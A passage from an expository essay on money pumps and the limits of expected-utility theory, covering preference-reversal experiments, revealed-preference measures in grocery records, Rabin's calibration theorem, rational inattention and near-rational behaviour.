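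| Bet B | 35 chances in 36 of gaining 400 points | 100 points lost | 386 points | 400 points |

The student had chosen B over A all three times. He had also priced each bet three times, each time valuing A at 500 points or more and B at 400. He explained that his price of 550 for A was roughly a third of 1,600, and that he had gone as high as he could for B. For both bets, he seems to have started from the prize and ignored what he might lose. Psychologists have suggested that people often do this when they set a price, and that the size of the prize matters less to them when they choose directly between bets.

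Lichtenstein proposed to sell him bet A for 550 points, exchange it for bet B, and buy bet B back for 401. He agreed to each step, which left him with no bet and 149 points fewer. His prices implied that he was indifferent between bet A and 550 points, and between bet B and 400 points. The extra point she paid for B gave him a reason to sell it. If she had charged him 549 points for A instead of 550, he would have strictly wanted every trade, and she would still have gained 148.

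The trades took place only in conversation. The student said "I'm losing money" before the first round was over, and soon asked how many times they were going to do this. But he did not want to change any of his answers. He would still be happier playing B, and he didn't feel that A was worth only 399 points, the most he could have asked for it without contradicting himself. He said he might change something if he had more time to think. A person can evidently notice a money pump right away without knowing how to change the preferences that allow it.

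### What people learn from losing

Economists were sceptical. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work, reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). But real payments made little difference to the overall rate of reversals, both in their experiments and in those Lichtenstein and Slovic had run in 1973.

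Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later re-examined the evidence in *Preference Reversals* and came to a different view. When the payments gave people a reason to state their true values, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. If they are right, a trader can't rely on a reversal to recur, because the errors will differ from one round to the next.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, introduced trading against inconsistent people into the study of preference reversals. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, then put participants through a losing cycle of trades whenever their choices and prices were inconsistent. Loomes and colleagues report that participants who faced the same bets again quickly learned to give answers that nobody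 could exploit, and that they applied what they had learned to new pairs of bets.

In 2003, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that people applied the lesson even to imaginary gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly lowered the price they put on the unlikely large prize. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar results by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money.

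Participants in Chu and Chu's experiment had to make the trades, so their losses depended on the experimenters' rules and can't show how long anyone would keep trading voluntarily. The experiment is better evidence of how fast people learn when they lose money within minutes of a trade and the cause is obvious.

People learn less from ordinary markets, where nobody runs a money pump. When Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in such markets, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with practice, but preference reversals did not go away. One possible reason is that only some errors lose money in a market. Suppose someone values a bet at $4 but bids $6 for it in an auction where the winners all pay the same market price. If that price is $7, she doesn't buy, and if it is $3, she gets the bet for less than it is worth to her. Her mistake costs her money only when the price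 falls between $4 and $6.

### A money pump in the grocery records

Shops don't ask their customers to price bets, but they do record what people buy and at what prices. Economists can check these records for inconsistent choices by assuming that someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have had another for less prefers the first. Suppose a shopper buys fruit in two periods:

| | Price of apples | Price of pears | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other period's fruit |
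|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | $1 a kilo | $2 a kilo | 1 kilo of apples, 2 of pears | $5 | $4 |
| Period 2 | $2 a kilo | $1 a kilo | 2 kilos of apples, 1 of pears | $5 | $4 |

She buys the first basket in period 1 and the second in period 2, although each time the other basket is a dollar cheaper. If she prefers more fruit to less, no single utility function can explain both choices.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) uses these numbers to show how a trader could profit. Suppose the trader knows what the shopper will buy and already has a basket like her first one. In period 1 he sells her that basket for $5 and buys the second kind at the market for $4. In period 2 he sells her the second basket for $5 and buys the first kind for $4. He ends up with the same kind of basket he started with and $2 more.

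Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this profit into an index by dividing it by what the shopper spent. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two baskets, p₁ and p₂ for the prices in the two periods, and p₁·x₂ for the cost of the second basket at the first period's prices. The money pump index is then

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (1 + 1)/10 = 20%.

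For a longer cycle of inconsistent choices, one adds up the gain at every step in the same way.

The shopper pays the trader the same amount she would have paid at the market. The trader's $2 is what she could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order. The index therefore measures a missed saving, and a household can have a high score even if no trader has taken money from it. Echenique and colleagues call the trader a fictional character.

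They applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. Their data covered fourteen categories of goods, including coffee, eggs and ice cream. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, which gave 325 pairs of periods to compare for each household.

Of the 494 households, 396 were inconsistent at least once. Almost all of these inconsistencies appeared in pairs of periods, and searching for cycles of three or four periods added only one household. But the median inconsistent household had just two inconsistent pairs out of 325, and the typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213. Two inconsistent pairs involve at most four periods, so a trader who exploited both would make about $51 in two years, roughly 1% of what the household spent on this food.

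Even these small sums may come partly from errors in the data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they had coupons. When the researchers allowed for price errors as large as the typical recorded discount, none of the violations was statistically significant evidence that a household was inconsistent. Their test is lenient, as they acknowledge, but they had to reduce the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before it rejected consistency in about 5% of cases.

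Random spending can also look consistent. Dividing each household's budget among the goods at random produced violations of consistency in only three or four of the 494 households, far fewer than in the real data. A household that passes the test has therefore not necessarily chosen carefully.

The index was higher for poorer and smaller households. It was also somewhat higher for older and less educated ones, but those differences could have been due to chance.

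### Does an inconsistent shopper waste her income?

Most studies of inconsistent shopping use an older measure, the cost-efficiency index that the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. It treats a basket as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which her choices don't contradict each other, so a consistent shopper scores 1. In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the one she bought, so the index is 0.8.

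Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that many studies are wrong to say that a person with a score of 0.8 wastes 20% of their income. In one of his examples, scaled up here, a shopper spends $10 on a basket in each of two periods. She could have bought the second basket for $5 in the first period and the first basket for $8 in the second. Her index is 0.8, because removing either comparison resolves the contradiction and the second requires the smaller cut to her budget. But buying the baskets in the opposite order would have cost her $13 instead of $20, a saving of 35%. Her money pump index is also 35%, because it counts both differences.

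Echenique also shows that the cost-efficiency index can fail to reflect how often someone is inconsistent. In one example, Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. With the prices and tastes in the example, both score 0.8, although most people would call Alice more consistent.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the index is easy to interpret if it is described correctly. If a shopper scores 0.9, then whatever her utility function is, she could have reached the same utility for about 10% less in at least one period. For some utility function, she could never have saved noticeably more than 10%. The score therefore describes the period in which she did worst, under the most favourable account of her tastes. Echenique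 recommends an earlier version of this wording, so the two sides mostly agree about what the number means, though his doubts about using it to rank people like Alice and Bob remain.

The grocery data also look different under the two measures. The typical money pump index was about 6%, while the typical cost-efficiency index was only about 2.4% below 1.

Lanier and colleagues offer a measure that can be read directly as wasted money, but only if the shopper's utility function for food stays the same and she cares only about her total utility over all the periods. They let the trader rearrange the baskets from all the periods in whatever order costs him least, and call his profit the total money pump. They prove that this profit equals the smallest amount the shopper can have overpaid for her total utility, whatever her utility function is.

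A sensible shopper may not fit that assumption. Polisson and Quah describe someone who buys one unit each of two foods when both cost $1, and two units of each during a festival, when both cost $2. She spends $2 and then $8. If she had bought the larger basket in normal times and the smaller one during the festival, she would have spent $4 each time, so her total money pump is $2, or 20% of her spending. But her money pump index is zero, because she couldn't have bought the festival basket with the $2 she spent in normal times, and so her choices don't contradict each other. She may just want to eat more at a festival. A trader who buys food cheaply beforehand and sells it to her then is doing what many shops do, not taking her through a cycle of trades that leaves her where she started.

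### Could the shopper have missed the difference?

A shopper may also choose inconsistently because she can't tell similar baskets apart. Dziewulski (2018) proved in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* that the cost-efficiency index can always be interpreted this way. An index of e corresponds to a shopper who needs a basket to be 1/e times as large before she is sure to notice the improvement. With an index of 0.8, for example, the basket must be 25% larger.

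To see why, we can take any basket the shopper could have afforded and shrink it to 80% of its size, so that it costs at most 80% of what she spent. An index of 0.8 means, apart from borderline cases, that some utility function ranks her actual choice at least as high as every basket in that price range. The full-sized basket may be better than her choice, but it is only 25% larger than one that is no better. If she overlooks improvements of that size, she has no reason to regret what she bought.

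This threshold may vary from basket to basket, unlike the fixed threshold in the simplest model of Luce's coffee drinker. Dziewulski applied the stricter, fixed-threshold model to the same grocery records in an earlier paper, *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (2016). He estimated a median threshold of about 1.07 for the 396 inconsistent households, so the median household would notice a basket about 7% larger. On a monthly bill of $213, that is about $15 worth of food.

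Few households would probably overlook $15 on a bill. The estimate is the smallest threshold that could explain their choices if poor perception were the only cause, but coupons or changing tastes could account for some of the inconsistencies. Still, a household might not notice that a varied basket of food is slightly smaller than last month's. If the estimate is right, a shop could shrink everything in the basket by about 6% before the typical inconsistent household would be sure to notice.

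### The same people in a shop and an experiment

A trader looking for customers to exploit might hope that people who shop inconsistently are inconsistent about other things too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 consecutive months, and they invited the same customers to take part in an experiment. In each of 22 rounds, participants divided 100 tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would pay out. The value of a token differed between the accounts and changed from round to round.

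| | Supermarket | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost-efficiency index | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Customers with no inconsistent choices | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| Customers whose choices were clearly more consistent than chance | 23% | 77% |

The averages are almost the same, but a customer's scores in the two settings were practically unrelated. Chen and colleagues got the same result with three other measures, including the money pump index. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, correlations between scores for decisions about risk, sharing money and buying food ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, scores for different foods or different years were only weakly related.

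The last row of the table suggests one explanation. To estimate what chance would produce, the researchers kept each customer's budgets but shuffled how she divided her money between the goods. For most customers, the real supermarket choices were not clearly more consistent than the shuffled ones. If a low score in the shop is largely noise, it won't help a trader predict what the customer will do next. The study can't show whether a more stable weakness, such as a preference reversal, would carry over between settings.

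### Why don't traders do this for a living?

The LessWrong discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* describes a months-long search that found no convincing case. People's preferences do contain cycles, so it may seem surprising that nobody makes a business of exploiting them.

One reason is that the sums are small. To make $51 from a typical inconsistent household in two years, a trader would have to predict its purchases, store food between periods and deliver it. Predicting the purchases might be the easiest part, because Lanier and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a trader needs to know only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs, not their order. But he would still have to hold enough stock to wait for the right prices. If he could store food that cheaply, he could buy it when prices were low and sell it to anyone when they were high, without looking for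 inconsistent customers.

Finding the right customer also costs money. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a victim who changes her preferences once she notices the cycle can be pumped only a few times. Lichtenstein's student noticed the problem in the first round. If a trader earns g dollars a round for n rounds, the scheme is profitable only when n × g exceeds what he spent finding the cycle. The agent with the pen, which loses 2 cents a round, would have to go round 500 times to cover a search that cost $10.

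Competition would reduce the profit further. If one trader sells the pen for a penny and 2 cents, another can offer it for a penny and 1 cent, so the fee will tend to fall until it barely covers the cost of trading. Economists disagree about whether traders would eventually drive inconsistent consumers out of the market, and Echenique and colleagues take no position.

People can also protect themselves without having consistent preferences. Loomes and colleagues observe that outside the laboratory, obvious money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks. They think people avoid these mainly through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. The same habits would lead someone to refuse a stranger's offer of a series of swaps, whatever her preferences between pens and paperclips.

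Some of the examples in the LessWrong discussion come close to a money pump. One commenter knew of a man who would buy a new games console, realise that he could no longer pay his rent, and sell the console to a friend for much less than he had paid. A few months later he would do much the same again. Each round left him with less money and no console, but he had the use of the console for a while, and other readers thought he was just bad at planning ahead.

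Another commenter mentioned people who take out an expensive loan every month to get their pay two weeks early. They could stop paying interest by cutting back for a few months, yet some go on borrowing for decades. Someone replied that this could be a consistent choice for a person who cares very little about the future. Readers disagreed in the same way about gamblers, who may be paying for excitement. In both cases, an observer who sees only the payments can't tell whether the customer is paying to end up where she started or buying something she wants.

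The commenters cited penny auctions, in which bidders pay for every bid whether or not they win, as an example of customers learning. Where data were available, bidders seemed to realise gradually that they were losing money, and left. The auction company needed a steady supply of new customers, as would a trader who relied on money pumps.

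## At what point does expected utility stop describing a real agent?

The reader with the paperclip asked when the assumptions of expected-utility theory "stop representing the real world." The answer depends on whether someone uses the theory as a standard, to work out which choices fit an agent's aims and beliefs, or as a description, to predict what people will do. A trader who pays $2 for a swap that gains her nothing is evidence against the description but not the standard, just as a wrong sum isn't evidence against arithmetic. A failure to meet the standard counts against it only if people still think they chose well after they understand what the choice costs them.

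Economists have often proposed new theories because the old ones made wrong predictions. Cox and Sadiraj (2008), in *Risky decisions in the large and in the small*, give two examples. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli was puzzled by the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite average payout although nobody would pay much to play it. He suggested that people care about the logarithm of their money. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 because expected-utility theory also seemed to mispredict behaviour. Small bets are a good test of expected-utility theory because it predicts that people will hardly mind the risk.

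### How much should a small risk matter?

Suppose an agent has $50,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, and faces an even chance of winning or losing $100. Each extra dollar is worth slightly less to it than the one before, so the possible loss matters slightly more than the possible gain. The most it would pay to avoid the bet is its risk premium. For a small bet that pays nothing on average, and a smooth utility function u,

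premium ≈ ½ · A · σ², with A = −u″(w)/u′(w).

Here σ² is the variance of the bet, and A is the agent's risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the agent's wealth w grows. Paying a premium π lowers the agent's utility by about π · u′(w). Taking the bet lowers its expected utility by about −½σ² · u″(w), because the gain and the loss cancel out except for the effect of the utility function's curvature. Setting these two reductions equal and solving for π gives the formula.

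With logarithmic utility, A is 1/w. The variance of the bet is 100², or 10,000, so the premium is ½ × 10,000/50,000 = $0.10. The agent would therefore rather take the bet than pay a $1 fee to avoid it. The premium is proportional to the square of the stake, so for a $10 bet it is a tenth of a cent.

If the agent can win $110 instead of $100, the bet is worth $5 on average and the risk lowers its value by about 11 cents, so the agent should accept. With logarithmic utility, it would turn the bet down only if its total wealth were less than $1,100. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed in the 1960s and 1970s that an agent with any smooth utility function will accept a bet with a positive average payout once the stakes are small enough.

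Real people often refuse small favorable bets. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of clients of an American bank whose median wealth was more than $10 million. In the survey, 71% turned down a hypothetical bet with equal chances of losing $500 and winning $550. For a client with $10 million and logarithmic utility, the bet's average gain would be $25 and its risk premium about 1.4 cents.

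### Rabin's calibration theorem

A utility function that curves more sharply than the logarithm could explain these refusals, but only with absurd consequences. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone with such a function refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse any even bet in which she could lose $1,000, no matter how much she could win.

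The proof assumes that she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth and that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer. Let the last $100 she owns be worth one unit of utility. Since she refuses the bet, another $110 would add at most one unit. The final $100 of that $110 would then add at most 10/11 of a unit. But she would refuse the same bet after gaining the $110, so the next $110 can't add more than 10/11 of a unit either. Each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and even an unlimited gain can't be worth more than

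1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

For losses, the effect is reversed. Losing $110 lowers her utility by at least 1.1 units, because the first $100 lowers it by one unit and the next $10 lowers it by at least as much per dollar. Each further loss of $110 lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Nine such losses total $990 and lower her utility by at least 14.9 units, which is more than any gain could make up for.

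The proof works only if she refuses the small bet over a range of wealth levels, but that range doesn't have to include every possible level. For example, Mu and colleagues report that if she refuses the $110 bet whenever she has less than $300,000, then whenever she has less than $290,000 she must also refuse a bet with even chances of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million.

Few people would refuse that bet, so the theorem is strong evidence that people who turn down small favourable bets are not maximising the expected utility of their total wealth. It is weaker evidence that they shouldn't, because an adviser who accepts that standard can tell them to take the small bets.

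### Utility of income instead of wealth

The axioms of expected-utility theory don't specify what the prizes in a gamble are. Cox and Sadiraj argue in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* that Rabin's theorem therefore refutes only the version of the theory in which the prizes are amounts of total wealth. Economists often study auctions with another version, in which the prizes are amounts of income, meaning gains and losses from the decision at hand.

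Their example is an agent whose utility for an income of y dollars is y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and 0.1 + 0.9y otherwise. The agent's wealth does not appear in the formula, so it makes the same choice however rich it is. It would risk losing $100 on a 50-50 bet only if it could win at least about $149, so it always refuses to risk $100 to win $110. But it would risk $1,680 for an even chance to win $3,412. Rabin's conclusion doesn't follow because the agent measures every bet from zero, so its refusals at different levels of wealth can't be combined to show that it would refuse larger bets.

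However, a trader can exploit this agent by changing what counts as income. Suppose the trader owes the agent $100 and offers it an even chance of $3 or $213 instead. The agent's formula slightly favors the gamble, so it accepts. The trader then pays it $103 in advance, which leaves an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. If the agent now treats the $103 as its own and looks only at the remaining bet, it will pay up to about $11.86 to cancel it. The trader charges $11, and the agent ends up with $92 instead of the $100 he owed it.

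The agent could protect itself by adding up its income from both offers before accepting the first. But an agent that did this for all its decisions would be close to maximising the utility of its total wealth, and Rabin's theorem would apply again. Utility of income therefore seems more useful for describing how people choose than for deciding how they should choose.

Cox and Sadiraj also point out that prospect theory would face a similar problem if people refused certain small bets in which they could only gain. Similar calculations would then lead to absurd results, and loss aversion couldn't explain the refusals because there would be no losses. They leave open whether people actually refuse such bets.

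### Judging each bet alone

Rabin thought that people refuse small bets because they dislike losses and judge each bet separately. If someone counts each dollar gained as 1 and each dollar lost as −2, an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 has an average value of −45 to her, so she refuses it. If she already held the bet, she would pay up to $22.50 to get rid of it, because each dollar she pays also counts as −2.

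If a trader were paid $10 each to take over 1,000 such bets, and their results were independent, he could expect to make $15,000 and would have about three chances in a million of losing money. Rabin and Richard Thaler wrote in 2001 that people who choose in this way let others "take money from them with very high probability and very low risk" (quoted in Khaw, Li and Woodford, *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, 2020).

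Sometimes the trader doesn't need to take any risk. Suppose a woman has a ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning $10, and owes $7.50. A trader offers her $2.40 for the ticket. He also offers to pay her debt in exchange for her promise to give him $10 if the ticket loses. Many people would accept both offers if they considered them separately, because they prefer a sure gain to a risky one but a risky loss to a sure one.

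| | If she refuses both offers | If she accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket wins | $2.50 | $2.40 |
| The ticket loses | −$7.50 | −$7.60 |

She is 10 cents worse off either way, and the trader is 10 cents better off. Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker proved in 2009 that people who judge bets separately will sometimes choose a combination of bets that is worse than another in this way. The only exceptions are people whose attitude to a given bet never changes with their wealth. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) extends the result to people who consider some decisions together and others apart.

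### Could other risks explain the refusals?

Most people already face much larger risks from their investments, jobs or health than from a $100 bet. Mu and colleagues show that these background risks make it even harder to justify refusing small bets. They assume only that someone accepts a bet if it raises her chance of finishing above some levels of wealth and doesn't lower her chance of finishing above any other.

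Suppose she has money in the stock market and wonders whether she will have at least $100,000 at the end of the year. The $110 bet can help only if she would otherwise be up to $110 short, and it can hurt only if she would otherwise have less than $100 to spare. The bet therefore makes her more likely to reach $100,000, unless her wealth is noticeably more likely to be just above that amount than just below it. The same is true of any other amount, so the bet improves her prospects overall if her wealth is uncertain enough.

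How much uncertainty is needed depends on the shape of the background risk. If the risk follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with thicker tails, a standard deviation of $1,997 is enough for the $110 bet. If it follows a normal distribution centred on $100,000, and the person's wealth can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of $10,498 is enough. Mu and colleagues put the standard deviation for $100,000 in a stock index fund at about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

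The argument requires the small bet to be independent of the other risks, but it does not require expected utility. It also applies to a loss-averse person who takes all her risks into account. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, had already shown that arguments like Rabin's apply to many other theories. If someone with a lot of money in shares refuses the $110 bet, the most plausible explanation is that she isn't thinking about her shares. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that she ignores them because the possible results of the bet come to mind more easily than her other wealth.

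### Refusing a good bet by mistake

Khaw and his co-authors doubt that people really want to refuse good small bets. They suggest that people have an imprecise sense of amounts of money, much as they can only roughly judge the number of dots in a cloud. People allow for this by adjusting each impression towards the amounts they usually see.

If these adjustments shrink differences between amounts, a large prize will seem less large than it is. Suppose someone chooses between $10 for certain and an even chance of a bigger prize. With perfect perception and no dislike of risk, she would be indifferent if the prize were $20. In the model, she instead takes the gamble half the time when

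prize / sure amount = (1/p)^(1/β),

where p is the chance of winning and β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how precise her impressions are. If β is 0.8, the prize has to be about $23.80. She would need the same percentage increase if all the amounts were ten times smaller, whereas with a smooth utility function her caution should almost disappear.

The model also explains why people don't always make the same choice when they see the same gamble again. Khaw and his co-authors found that people whose choices were more random also tended to be more cautious about small gambles, and other researchers replicated this finding. Other experiments have found that people become more cautious when they have to keep something else in mind. These results are hard to explain if caution is simply a matter of taste.

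If this account is right, small-stakes refusals count against expected utility theory only as a description of how people choose. The people in the model want more money and use the best rule they can, given their imprecise impressions of the amounts. They might change their minds if they used a calculator. But the account doesn't rule out the other accounts, since people may both misjudge amounts and dislike losses.

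### When thinking costs more than the deal

If someone values her time at $20 an hour, three minutes are worth a dollar, so it would not make sense for her to spend five minutes working out whether a swap would gain or lose her a dollar. The standard theory, however, assumes that thinking takes no time or effort and that the agent has already compared all its options.

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets this standard. Suppose a shopper is looking for a used lamp. The lamps she finds are worth anything from $0 to $10 to her, with every value equally likely, and looking at each one takes time she values at 20 cents. Looking at one more lamp would improve on a lamp worth r dollars by (10 − r)²/20 dollars on average. This equals 20 cents when r is 8, so she should take the first lamp worth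 at least $8. She will look at five lamps on average, and her average gain after subtracting the value of her time will be $8.

In this case satisficing is the best policy, but she had to know how the values were distributed and do some algebra to find the right standard. That takes time too, so she should first have asked whether the calculation was worth doing. Answering that question also takes time, so the same question arises again, without end, which is called the regress problem. An agent whose thinking always takes time can't justify every decision about how long to think, and at some point it must rely on a habit or a guess.

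Simon's shopper can avoid the algebra by starting with any standard, raising it if she finds good lamps quickly, and lowering it if she doesn't. A standard of $7 would give her about $7.83 on average, only 17 cents less than the best policy. This makes the regress less worrying for small purchases, if she can recognise them. She may mistake a free trial that turns into a five-year contract for a small purchase.

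### Paying attention only when it matters

Economists have also tried to include the cost of attention in the theory itself. In the version that Christopher Sims developed around 2003, called rational inattention, an agent chooses how much to find out before it acts. It maximises

E[u(a, s)] − λ · I(a; s),

where a is its action, s is the state of the world, and λ is the cost of a unit of information. I(a; s) is the mutual information between the action and the state, which measures how closely the agent's behaviour depends on the facts. If its action always reveals how a fair coin landed, for example, the mutual information is about 0.69 units. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the agent then takes action a in state s with probability

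P(a | s) = P(a) · e^(u(a, s)/λ) / Σ P(b) · e^(u(b, s)/λ),

where P(a) is how often it takes that action overall and the sum covers every available action b.

Suppose that half of the swaps a trader offers would gain the agent $1, the other half would lose it $1, and a unit of information costs $1. Finding out for certain whether a swap is good would cost 69 cents, but knowing is worth only 50 cents on average. The agent therefore buys less information and accepts about 73% of the good swaps and 27% of the bad ones. It earns about 23 cents per offer, before subtracting the 11 cents it spends on information. If the stakes were $10 instead, it would almost never make a mistake.

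Now suppose only one offer in ten is good. The formula implies that the agent will refuse every offer without looking when the stakes are below about $2.20, much as someone might ignore unsolicited offers at the door. This protects the agent from most bad trades, but it also misses the good ones.

Rational inattention is best understood as describing an agent who has learned from experience what is worth checking. If a trader starts making this agent worse offers than she is used to, she may accept too many of them until she adjusts. Rational inattention doesn't solve the regress problem, because the agent would have to solve a difficult maximisation problem to find out how much attention to give.

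### How much can a small cost explain?

The café owner lost hardly anything when her stock of coffee beans was slightly off, and many small mistakes are like this. Economists call behaviour near-rational if it isn't the best available but leaves the person only slightly worse off.

Akerlof and Yellen showed in the 1980s that near-rational behaviour can have large effects on the economy. Suppose a firm whose price is a fraction x away from the best price loses a fraction x² of its profits. If the money supply falls by 5% and the best price falls by the same amount, a firm that leaves its price alone loses only 0.25% of its profits. But if most firms do this, customers with 5% less to spend will buy almost 5% fewer goods. Akerlof and Yellen call the loss to each firm second-order and the effect on the economy first-order.

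Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, estimated how much people would lose by ignoring changes in income tax. Economists measure the response by an elasticity, the percentage change in hours worked when take-home pay changes by 1%. Studies of individual tax reforms often find smaller elasticities than comparisons between countries. Chetty asked whether the difference might come from people who don't adjust their hours because it isn't worth the trouble.

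For most of the tax changes in these studies, ignoring the change would cost a worker less than 1% of her earnings. Allowing for costs of this size was enough to reconcile the different findings, and the pooled studies implied an elasticity of 0.33 for the hours of people who work. The share of earnings that such a worker loses by not adjusting is roughly

½ · 0.33 · (change in take-home pay)².

If a worker who earns $40,000 a year doesn't adjust to a 10% change in hourly pay, she loses about 0.17%, or $66 a year. If she tolerates losses of up to 1%, she might ignore a change of almost 25%. Her failure to adjust is weak evidence of what she wants in the long run, though, because she may adjust when she next changes jobs.

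Chetty doesn't claim to know what the cost is, but mentions the trouble of changing jobs, inattention and misunderstanding of the tax rules. The trouble of changing jobs fits expected-utility theory if one counts it among the consequences of a choice, while a misunderstanding is a mistaken belief. An economist who sees only that people don't respond can't tell whether the theory has failed or has left out a cost.

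There is therefore no single sum at which expected utility theory stops describing people. Someone who refuses to pay a dollar for a worthless swap behaves as the theory predicts, but the same person may ignore a tax change that costs her hundreds of dollars a year. Whether the theory describes her behavior depends on how hard the loss is to see and how much trouble it would be to avoid.

### Choices that vary from day to day

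The theory also assumes that an agent's valuations stay the same until its circumstances or beliefs change. But people often choose differently when researchers ask them the same question twice, which makes it harder to tell when they have violated an axiom.

One example is the common ratio effect, in which people switch from the safer prize to the riskier one when both chances of winning fall by the same proportion, as Gustafsson's gambler did. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a 2023 count in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with this effect. Some of that evidence may come from random errors. Suppose someone follows expected-utility theory but makes more mistakes when the options are closer in utility. If she chooses the safer option 80% of the time in the first problem, a common error model predicts she will choose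 it only 72% of the time in the second, because lowering the chances brings the options closer in utility. An observer who expected the two percentages to be equal would wrongly conclude that she violates independence.

Errors of this kind can bring her choices closer to an even split, but they can't make her choose the riskier option most of the time in the second problem. Adding errors doesn't solve Rabin's problem either. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds that even when choices are random, predictions about large bets based only on small ones can be counterintuitive.

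### Which failures cost the agent money?

A trader can't always profit when real agents depart from expected utility theory. Often the agents only miss a gain, like the mug owners who refused a free exchange or the grocery shoppers who overlooked savings, which the money pump index measured. The same departure can let a trader profit or make the agent miss a gain, depending on what the agent does when it is unsure.

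| Idealisation | What breaks it | Can a trader collect a fee? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect discrimination: the agent notices every difference | Differences in price or quality that are too small to notice | Yes, if the agent accepts swaps that look like ties. If it compares each offer with its starting point, it loses no more than its threshold. If it refuses all apparent ties, it only misses small gains. |
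| Completeness: the agent can compare any two options | Goods that are better in some ways and worse in others | Yes, if the agent ignores what it has already turned down. If it keeps what it has when it can't compare, it only misses gains. |
| Free deliberation: thinking costs nothing | Deals worth less than the time needed to assess them | Yes, if the agent accepts offers it hasn't checked. If it ignores small offers, it only misses gains. |
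| Indifference to the status quo: what the agent already has makes no difference to its ranking | Attachment to possessions, and judging each bet as a separate gain or loss | Not from an agent that only refuses free trades or good bets. But a trader can charge one that pays to get rid of good bets, or that measures each offer from a new starting point. |
| Stable valuations: the agent values the same option in the same way each time | Preference reversals and random errors | Yes, if he can predict a reversal and the agent hasn't yet learned to avoid it. Random errors may earn him an occasional fee but don't give him a reliable cycle. |
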